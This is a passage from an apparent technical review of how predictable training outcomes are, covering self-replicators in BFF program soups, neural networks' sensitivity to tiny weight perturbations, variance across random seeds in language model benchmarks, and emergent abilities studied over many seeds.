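Compression reveals a replicator only after it has spread. In July 2026 a Google team that again included Agüera y Arcas published *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a re-examination with a more direct test. They run a program next to random noise, take whatever it wrote over the noise, run that next to fresh noise, and so on five times. They repeat the whole chain with different noise and count how many of the 64 bytes are consistently preserved. A program that scores at least 48 counts as a self-replicator. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but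 they found that any value from about 20 upwards gives similar results.

The test can detect replicators that appear and die out before they fill much of the soup. For a takeover, a replicator must therefore both appear and spread. If replicators appear at a steady rate $a$ per epoch, and each has a chance $s$ of spreading before other programs overwrite it, takeovers start at a rate of $a \times s$. The same 40% could come from frequent replicators that usually die out or from rare ones that usually spread, and compression alone cannot distinguish these cases.

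Over 100 seeds, the first replicator appeared after an average of about 2.5 million interactions. If the waiting times are roughly exponential, as they would be under a constant hazard rate, the standard error of that average is about 10%. A single run could still easily take a tenth of the average or three times the average.

The 2024 and 2026 papers use different variants, so the gap between their times does not measure how long a replicator takes to spread. In a soup of $2^{17}$ programs, 2.5 million interactions would take only about 38 epochs, whereas most of the 2024 soups were still quiet after 16,000. But the main version in the 2026 work has a single copy instruction that also moves the reading head forward, which makes a copy loop easier to write.

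### Whether the soup is a good way to find replicators

Agüera y Arcas had earlier attributed the replicators to mergers, in which short fragments of code that sometimes generate more code spread through the soup, collide and combine into larger replicators. The chapter calls this process "far more important than random mutation in generating novelty". In one run described in his Nautilus essay, imperfect replicators were competing by about 2 million interactions, and a whole-tape replicator emerged from them at about 5.6 million.

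Knierim and colleagues compared the soup with methods in which programs never interact. Some of these methods draw complete programs at random, while others start with random programs and keep mutating their bytes. Each interaction in the soup changes up to two programs, so 2.5 million interactions count as 5 million programs tested.

| Method | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
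| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| New random programs, byte frequencies taken from soups shortly before takeover | 1,700,000 |
| New random programs, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutating 1% of bytes per round, all values equally likely | 440,000,000 |
| Mutating 1% of bytes per round, half instructions or the value 64 | 990,000 |

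The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads one program length apart, in position to copy. With these bytes, drawing programs at random takes about 1/53 as many tests as the soup. Knierim and colleagues report a factor of roughly 25, which matches what you get by counting the soup's interactions instead of the programs tested.

The advantage depends on choosing the bytes well. When all byte values are equally likely, drawing new programs is about six times slower than the soup, and mutating 1% of bytes per round is almost ninety times slower. The people who chose the better distributions knew which bytes were instructions and, in the last case, what a copy loop needs. So the soup is faster than blind search but slower than a simple random search that uses a little of this knowledge.

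A second set of experiments tested mergers directly. Knierim and colleagues define a merger as the copying of a run of bytes that no program had copied together before. They cancelled any interaction whose merger drew on too long a chain of earlier mergers or on too many separate pieces. With this test, replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they did not take over. Earlier work had concluded that such limits stop replicators from emerging.

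This removes the main support for the claim that replicators have to be built up from smaller ones, but it does not show that random mutation produces them in the original soup. Replicators arise there even when the simulator makes no random changes, in which case every new byte must come from programs acting on themselves or each other. Takeover also still requires interaction, since programs that never meet cannot overwrite one another.

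### The order of later changes

The order of events may be more predictable than their timing. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used 32-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. Programs that correctly evaluated a polynomial got more chances to interact, but they still had to copy themselves. Across 100 seeds, the first replicators to dominate were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled the whole tape. Later, compact replicators built on a single block-copy instruction, LDIR, reliably displaced them.

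This order arose because the compact programs survived random damage more often and left room on the tape for code that solved the tasks. They also took over, though more slowly, when solving the tasks did not affect a program's chances. A forecaster who understood this could predict which kind would win, but not necessarily when. The averages over 100 seeds are a poor guide to the pace of any single run, because averaging abrupt changes that happen at different times produces a smooth curve.

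### When no replicator appears

The 2024 experiment also included SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can express any computation, and self-replicators are possible in it, but none arose in the soups the team ran. The upper bound from zero occurrences applies only to soups of the same size run for the same time.

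A system can produce replicators in long runs even if a thousand shorter runs produce none. Knierim and colleagues tested a restricted version of BFF in which they blocked all copying, so that bytes could change only by adding or subtracting one. Replicators became far rarer but had still appeared in 40% of runs after 50 million epochs. If the hazard rate was constant, it was about one in 100 million per epoch. At that rate, a thousand such soups, each run for 16,000 epochs, would have had an 85% chance of producing no replicator.

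Cicala and colleagues found a similar case when they removed LDIR and its close relatives from the Z80 instruction set. A different compact replicator consistently took over when programs benefited from solving tasks. Without that benefit, the takeover was extremely slow and still incomplete after ten million epochs.

A proof can sometimes rule out self-replication where observation cannot. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation but cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication. Its computing elements, called heads, move along a row and mark the cells they leave. A head stops when it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another has marked, so no head can pass on the information needed to build a copy. This holds for every starting pattern and any length of run.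 No such proof can rule out replicators in SUBLEQ, where they are known to be possible, and we cannot tell from the soups run so far how long one would take to appear.

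## Training the same network again

The thousand soups differed in almost every byte from the start, so they cannot show how small a change can alter a run. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested this on neural networks by changing as little as one weight and keeping everything else the same.

Most of their tests used ResNet-20, an image classifier with about a million weights. It learned to sort the small photographs of a dataset called CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each test had four steps:

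1. Train the network from random weights up to a chosen step $t$.
2. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same random distortions of the images.
4. Compare the two finished networks.

The team also made the arithmetic deterministic and checked that two unperturbed copies were identical after training, so the perturbation caused every difference between the finished networks. Earlier experiments of this kind gave the copies different data from step $t$ onwards, so their results combined the network's sensitivity with the effect of continually adding new differences.

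Kwok and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation relative to the random starting weights, so a 1% perturbation is a hundredth as large as those weights taken together. They perturbed the weights either in the direction of one extra training step on a random batch or with random noise spread over the weights.

### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the distance between the two sets of weights, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. But networks with distant weights may do the same job equally well, so researchers also look at what lies between them. They average the two networks weight by weight, in varying proportions, and test each average. The loss barrier is the largest rise in error along this line:

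$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B) \Big].$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the two networks and $L$ is the error. Two networks with a barrier near zero are "linearly mode connected", and Kwok and colleagues treat them as having reached the same solution, meaning that both lie in one low-error region.

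A high barrier can be misleading because it can separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with two neurons can compute $\max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$, with one neuron for each term. With weights $(1, -1)$ it outputs the absolute value of $x$, and with weights $(-1, 1)$ the neurons are swapped but the output is the same. Averaging the two sets of weights gives $(0, 0)$, and a network with those weights always outputs 0. The barrier is therefore large, but it disappears if we swap the neurons of one network. For this reason, Kwok and colleagues also measured the barrier after re-ordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible.

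The remaining measure, Angular CKA, compares the two networks' internal representations. It takes each network's output from the last block of layers for 1,000 images and checks whether images with similar outputs in one network also have similar outputs in the other. The result is an angle, from 0° for matching representations to 90° for unrelated ones.

### One weight in a million

A perturbation of 0.01% before the first training step was enough to produce a large barrier. Changing a single weight at that point by much less than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware was also enough. Two runs with the same seed can therefore end up as different networks unless the arithmetic is also deterministic.

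This extreme sensitivity fades early in training. The same small perturbations caused much lower barriers when applied after about 125 of the 25,000 steps (0.5%). Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% had any effect on the barrier. Some training choices reduced the sensitivity, such as a wider and shallower network or a longer warm-up, the early period in which the step size grows from zero. Combining these two helped more but did not remove the barriers from perturbations at the start. The evidence on other choices is less clear. The paper's main text reports that larger batches make training more stable, but its appendix reports higher barriers with them.

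All this made almost no difference to accuracy. In every setting, the perturbed networks classified between 88% and 90% of the test images correctly.

Pretrained networks were far more stable. The team trained a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it, training it further on a new task, CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1% at the start of fine-tuning gave barriers of 0.00, so both copies finished in the same low-error region. Their weights still moved apart, to a distance of about 39 after a perturbation of 0.001% and about 40 after one of 1%.

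Language models followed this pattern less neatly. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned snapshots of Sellam and colleagues' BERT models, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the 2-million-step snapshot was the least stable, with the highest barriers, but also the most accurate after fine-tuning, at 91%, compared with 89% and 84% for the earlier snapshots. OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, also became less stable with more pre-training when the team fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. These fine-tuning results average only two runs each, so the size of the trend is less certain than its direction.

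### Whether this is chaos

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where a small difference $\delta$ grows on average as

$$\lVert\delta(t)\rVert \approx \lVert\delta(0)\rVert\, e^{\lambda t}$$

until it is about as large as the system allows. The rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and it is positive in a chaotic system. Exponential growth gives forecasters a fixed exchange rate between precision and time. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely gains about twenty days of forecast, because a thousand is about ten doublings.

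Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth over training and found it in neither the weight distance nor the barrier. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were so alike that they averaged them together. Under exponential growth, a difference that starts a thousand times smaller would stay a thousand times smaller until the larger one levelled off. Training is very sensitive to initial conditions, but these results do not fit the standard mathematical description of chaos.

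Training also differs from the weather because it ends. The step size usually shrinks towards zero, so the weights settle, and there is no long run over which to average an exponent. Farid adds that the data and the step size keep changing during training, so the rule that updates the weights differs from one step to the next.

Studies of smaller networks give contrary evidence. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) trained pairs of simple networks from nearly identical starting points and found that the distance between them grew exponentially for about 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. Whether the distance grew this way depended on the step size, and training was most efficient near the step size at which it did so from every starting point tested. A follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026),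 found the same pattern, with networks needing the fewest epochs to reach 90% accuracy where nearly all starting points were sensitive to small changes.

The exponential growth is transient, so the two sets of results might be compatible. Kwok and colleagues found that the sensitivity is concentrated in the first 0.5% of training, and a short burst of exponential growth that early would be hard to see on a curve covering the whole run. But nobody has shown that their networks had such a burst.

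Knowing when a training run is sensitive to small errors is more useful to a forecaster than knowing whether to call it chaotic. A training run is most sensitive at the beginning, whereas a chaotic system keeps amplifying small errors indefinitely. Earlier experiments found that after the first few epochs, two copies of a network end up in the same low-error region even if they are trained on data in a different order. Someone who has the network at that point can therefore find out which region it will reach by training a copy. This still means simulating the rest of the run, but the simulation no longer has to be exact.

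### Different solutions or different coordinates

Re-ordering the neurons did not lower the barriers in the ResNet-20 experiments. Kwok and colleagues took this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, and the copies' internal representations differed more when the barriers were higher. They acknowledged that a better alignment method might lower the barriers.

For transformers, the type of network behind language models, better methods have done so. A transformer has many more symmetries than the order of its neurons. One is in its attention mechanism, which decides how much one token should draw on another by multiplying a "query" vector $q$ by a "key" vector $k$. If we multiply every query by an invertible matrix $M$ and every key by $M^{-\top}$, the product is

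$$(qM)(kM^{-\top})^\top = qMM^{-1}k^\top = qk^\top,$$

so the network behaves exactly as before with completely different weights. There are infinitely many such matrices, and re-ordering neurons cannot undo them.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) searched over a wide range of these transformations and found paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained image transformers, and between independently trained copies of the language model GPT-2. Re-ordering alone had often failed to find such paths. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) transformed both networks towards each other instead of fitting one to the other. The barriers between the networks were close to zero for language models with 160 million weights and small for models with more than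 a billion.

These transformations don't change what each network computes, so the low barriers are genuine. A high barrier between the raw weights of two transformers is therefore little evidence that they learned different things. A low barrier is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because it is calculated from the average error over many examples. Kwok and colleagues point out that linearly connected networks can still perform differently on individual examples. To find out whether two training runs produced the same behaviour, we have to compare the networks' answers.

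### Fifty small language models

Van der Wal and colleagues' PolyPythias are language models in five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), with ten training runs from different seeds at each size. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual questions was much weaker.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

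Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their choices were unrelated. With four options, all chosen equally often, $p_e$ is 25%. The kappa of about 0.5 between seeds then means two models choose the same option on about 62.5% of questions.

Two models can disagree this often and still get the same score. Suppose both answer 1,000 questions and give different answers to 375. If the first model alone is right on 140 of these, the second alone on another 140, and both are wrong on the remaining 95, their scores are equal.

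Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, so the later disagreement was not simply left over from the random starting weights. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was an artefact of all the models first settling on the same wrong answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the ten seeds at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p \log(p/q)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ are the same. For the first 16 steps, every model still treated all tokens as about equally likely. Up to about step 256, the models rapidly became more alike as they learned how common each token is.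 Then they began to use context and moved apart until about step 2,000, as each got better at prediction in a different way. After that they slowly converged again.

Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. This suggests that the choice of seed matters less as models grow, at least up to 410 million weights. Common words and function words such as "the" came to depend little on the seed, but on rare words the models were further apart at the end than at the beginning. An average over all text would hide this difference because most of the text is common words.

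Some of the stability in the PolyPythias scores also means very little. On four of the eight tests that van der Wal and colleagues used for accuracy, models of every size did no better than guessing, and ten models that guess will all score close to chance, whatever they have learned. The evidence that averages repeat comes from the other four tests: ARC (Easy) and SciQ, which contain science questions; PIQA, which covers everyday physical situations; and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

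### Two runs that went wrong

On those four tests, van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error.

Both outliers were among the ten runs at the largest size. If all fifty runs had been equally likely to fail, the chance of that would have been about 4%, which is some evidence that larger models were more at risk. With only ten runs, the failure rate at that size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%.

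The team then looked for signs of trouble in the weights. They described each snapshot by 14 statistics, such as the average size and spread of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that sorted the snapshots into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to earlier states. These deviations began long before their test scores dropped.

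This worked only in hindsight, not as an early warning. The team needed at least the first 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps, or 84% of the computing, to predict its final accuracy reliably.

With complete runs, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten largest models. States learned from the 31-, 70- and 160-million-weight models explained 96% or 97%, but those learned from the 14-million-weight models explained only 18%. The high percentages are less impressive than they look, because seed 4 is far below the rest in the fitted results. A method that identified this one bad run and treated the other nine as identical would already explain about 90% of the variation.

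Van der Wal and colleagues also argue that small models are a good guide to larger ones. Measures of how much linguistic information the models had stored followed almost the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.94 or higher. Any two curves that rise early and then level off will be highly correlated, so this is better evidence that small models can be used to predict the general course of training than that they can be used to predict what a larger model will do.

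### Why averages repeat

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) offers an explanation for the stable averages, based on many repeated trainings of image classifiers. Each image has its own chance of being classified correctly by a new run, and errors on different images are roughly independent. A run that happens to get one image right is therefore no more likely to get the next one right, and these chance differences cancel out over a large test.

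If question $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of a correct answer, the standard deviation of the score on $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Suppose each run's answers to a quarter of the questions on a test are right or wrong like independent tosses of a fair coin, and every run gives the same answers to the rest. The standard deviation of the score across seeds is then $0.25/\sqrt{n}$ for a test of $n$ questions, or 2.5 percentage points for 100 questions and 0.25 points for 10,000. The score is more predictable on a longer test, even though more of the answers depend on the seed.

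On this account, most of a "good" seed's advantage is luck on a particular test set. The paper cites an earlier result in which two seeds differed by 1.3 points on the CIFAR-10 test images, but it finds that runs of a standard training differ much less in their accuracy on new images of the same kind. Real differences between runs did appear once the step size was so large that accuracy began to fall. The two PolyPythias outliers look like a similar case, since their training went wrong and they did worse on several tests.

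### Seven billion weights

The largest of the PolyPythias is much smaller than a modern language model. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 and 7 billion weights each. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The spread in scores between seeds was less than one percentage point on all but two of the benchmarks.

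These results also test whether independent errors can explain the spread. For a given average score $p$, independent answers cannot produce a standard deviation above $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The last column of the table gives this limit, calculated from the 95% intervals that Madaan and colleagues report. All spreads are in percentage points, averaged over 21 snapshots taken during training.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score | Spread between seeds | Limit for independent answers |
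|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions), choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, scoring the text of each answer | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
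| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The first four rows fit the explanation well. The spread is largest on the shortest tests. The spreads for HellaSwag and COPA are close to those in the coin-toss example above, which were 0.25 points for 10,000 questions and 2.5 points for 100.

The spread exceeds the limit on MMLU with letters, Big Bench Hard and three benchmarks outside the table, so a run's answers on these tests must be correlated to some extent. On MMLU with letters the models were guessing, and one possible cause is that each run preferred certain letters, which would shift thousands of answers at once. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, the same models did better than chance and the spread fell below the limit. The excess on Big Bench Hard might come from skills that only some runs learned, but the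 published figures are not enough to tell.

Measuring probabilities instead of right and wrong answers made the runs look even more alike. On HumanEval, the average score at the end of training was about 7 times the spread between seeds, while the average probability that the models gave to the correct solution was 124 times its spread. So the seeds differed more in which answers crossed the threshold for being correct than in what the models had learned.

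These ten models trained on only 210 billion tokens, about a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 2. On the same data, a 13-billion-weight model suddenly improved at answering MMLU questions by letter after about 800 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues trained only one model of that size, so they could not tell whether another seed would have improved at the same point. The ten shorter runs ended too early to show how much the timing of such a jump varies.

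### More seeds, and smaller effects

Not every study finds stable scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds, and their benchmark accuracies varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable in this study too, and so was the models' average error at predicting text. Prediction error can therefore be stable across seeds while scores on some benchmarks are not.

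*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found both kinds of result in the same models. It tested whether language models with 3 billion weights learn better if they first train on strings of matched brackets. Without the brackets, models trained from three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of general benchmarks. Training on brackets first raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so running the experiment with any one of these seeds would have led to the right conclusion.

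The results were different on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell which of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical. The three seeds differed by up to 1.6 points without the brackets, and the effect of the brackets ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so a gap of 1.6 points would be very unlikely if chance affected each answer independently. But the pairs cover only 67 grammatical patterns, with 1,000 pairs for each, and a run that handles one pattern differently can change hundreds of answers together. The number of patterns may therefore matter more than the number of pairs when estimating how much of a score is luck.

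*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studied the same kind of training in several languages and repeated each setup three times, starting with models of 154 million weights. Some setups helped in one run and hurt in another. An average score that repeats to within a point can still vary too much for a developer to tell whether a change improves it by half a point.

Fine-tuned models also vary from seed to seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the starting values of a small set of added weights. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences between training recipes too small for their method to detect. Scores varied even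 though every run began from the same pre-trained model, which had been enough to keep the copies in one low-error region in the image experiments of Kwok and colleagues.

A handful of runs is also too few to estimate the spread accurately, even when the scores are close together. The three baseline scores in the bracket experiment have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.13 to 1.6 points.

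Nobody appears to have published a set of complete training runs with more than 7 billion weights per model, and a developer who can afford only one such run cannot measure the spread between seeds. *Signal and Noise* (2025) offers a partial substitute. In ten runs of a model with a billion weights, the benchmarks whose scores varied most between seeds were also those whose scores fluctuated most between the last snapshots of a single run. Across benchmarks, these fluctuations explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. A developer could therefore estimate the ordinary spread of a score by testing the last few snapshots of one run. The method cannot estimate how often a run would go wrong as the two PolyPythias outliers did, because the last snapshots of a healthy run do not show whether other seeds would have failed.

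## Capabilities that some seeds learn and others do not

Madaan and colleagues saw one 13-billion-parameter model suddenly improve on MMLU, but could not tell whether a model trained with another seed would have done the same. Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, mostly with evidence from only one trained model at each size.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they had 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers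 suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind, beat chance once it had 540 billion weights.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), blamed the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability $q$, and an answer of $L$ digits counts only if every digit is right. If the errors are independent, the accuracy is $q^L$, while the average number of wrong digits is $L(1-q)$. For five digits, this gives:

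| Chance that each digit is right | Accuracy on whole answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The second column looks like a sudden ability and the third like steady progress, but both describe the same models. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the jumps disappeared. With enough extra test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the published emergent abilities looked like products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have any.

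Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability that small models gave to the right answer improved while their scores stayed flat, but this did not help to predict the size at which the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on exam benchmarks began to improve once a model's average error at predicting text fell below a certain value. The same threshold appeared under two continuous scores as well as under accuracy. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

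### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add or count, using 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. For each task, only the seed differed between models of the same size. The addition models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models learned to count from one number to another, as in "5, 6, 7, 8, 9", in sequences of up to 30 numbers, and were tested on sequences of 60. Both tests therefore measure whether a model has learned a method that works beyond the lengths it trained on. The team varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention mechanism.

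At many model sizes the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that failed at the longer lengths and another that did well. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The share of addition runs with accuracy above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

For each seed number, Zhao and colleagues also drew the usual graph of scores against size, with one run per size. They ranked the graphs by abruptness, which they measured by dividing the total rise by the typical step from one size to the next. Scores of 0, 1, 3, 88 and 90 would give an abruptness of 45, while five evenly spaced scores from 0 to 90 would give only 4. On the counting task, the graph for seed 93 jumps suddenly, while the one for seed 205 rises steadily.

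These two graphs are striking partly because they are the most extreme of 250. Networks of different sizes have unrelated starting weights even when they share a seed number, so each graph is in effect a series of independent draws, one from the runs at each size. The distribution of all the runs at a given size is much better evidence than any of the graphs.

### How a smooth change produces a jump

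Suppose, for example, that every failed run scores 0%, every successful run scores 90%, and the chance of success rises across four model sizes.

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score | Chance that three runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% | 73% |
| Second | 30% | 27% | 0% | 34% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% | 6% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% | 0.1% |

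The average score rises fairly evenly, from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%, although no run gets any of these scores. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the second and third sizes.

A developer who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing the score jump once from 0% to 90% and stay there. The jump comes at the second size with probability 15%, at the third with probability 34% and at the largest with probability 23%. The developer also has a 25% chance of seeing the score fall, because a larger model fails after a smaller one succeeded. Two developers with identical methods could therefore disagree about the size at which the ability appears, and a third might conclude that scaling had made the model worse.

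In general, if a share $p$ of runs succeed with an average score of $s$ and the rest fail with an average score of $f$, the overall average is

$$\text{average} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f,$$

and all three quantities can change with size. An average of 45% could mean that half the runs score 90%, or that every run scores 45%. In the first case, a developer who trains three models has an 88% chance of getting at least one good one. In the second, training more models of that size would not help.

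On the counting task, when Zhao and colleagues kept the models at four layers and made them wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The average among successful runs, here those above 50%, rose throughout. The dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the chance of success. Extrapolating from the falling part of the average curve would have wrongly predicted that still wider models would do even worse.

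### Whether the two clusters come from the scoring

Zhao and colleagues' accuracy figures count an answer only if every token is right, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to them too. To meet it, the team also used a continuous error measure. A model's loss on a token is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the correct one, which is 0.01 for a probability of 99% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The new measure takes the largest loss in each test sequence and averages it over all the sequences:

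$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x).$$

Here $X$ is the set of test sequences and $L_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of sequence $x$. The team chose the largest loss because errors are rare and an average would hide them. This error changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, so it has no threshold that could split similar runs into two groups.

The two clusters remained and were clearest for addition, at the sizes where successes and failures were most evenly balanced. For counting, the failed runs formed a wide bump instead of a tight cluster. Even in the clearest counting case, only about a quarter of the runs failed, leaving few to form a second peak.

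At least for these tasks, this result contradicts the claim that such jumps come only from the scoring method. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, and their argument does not explain why models of the same size should fall into two groups.

### The smallest size that can succeed

The clusters separated abruptly as the models grew. For addition, no model succeeded at the smallest sizes. A group of highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when depth varied, and at two heads per layer when width varied. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so someone training one model at each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

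Even if all of 200 runs failed, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The case for a true minimum is stronger in the counting task, where one-layer models, whatever their width, were almost perfect within their training lengths but never counted beyond them.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical minimum for the number of layers a transformer needs to solve a retrieval problem. The minimum depends on the problem's difficulty. For tasks like this, a forecaster can rule out success below the minimum without training anything. With enough layers, success is possible, but the forecaster cannot tell from the minimum how many seeds will succeed.

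### Eighty restarts of a pretrained model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from a trained one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random numbers for each mixture.

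When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% while another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all scored about 25% or better.

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score near 0% means that a model did not produce valid answers. The two groups differed in whether the models had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The models above 25% had also recovered some knowledge, but none reached the original model's level. The bimodality is therefore evidence about a narrow skill, and much weaker evidence about reasoning or knowledge.

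The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). At the 5% mixture, this loss formed clusters even among models whose accuracies were all near zero. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the groups.

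With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model three times as large, the same procedure gave scores around or above 25% for every restart at the 10% mixture. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training might explain part of the difference. The main text gives 80 restarts per mixture for both models, while the appendix gives 20 for the larger one. If the appendix is right, 20 successes out of 20 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

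Restarting the upper layers only approximates full retraining, because all 80 models inherited the same lower layers from one original training run. Kwok and colleagues found that image networks were most sensitive at the very beginning of training, and the restarted models had already passed that stage everywhere except in the replaced layers. Full retraining could therefore produce more variety. It could also produce less, because the researchers deliberately damaged the model and then gave it so few MMLU questions that it might or might not relearn the format. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model of this size acquires a skill, but it does not measure how often that happens in ordinary training.

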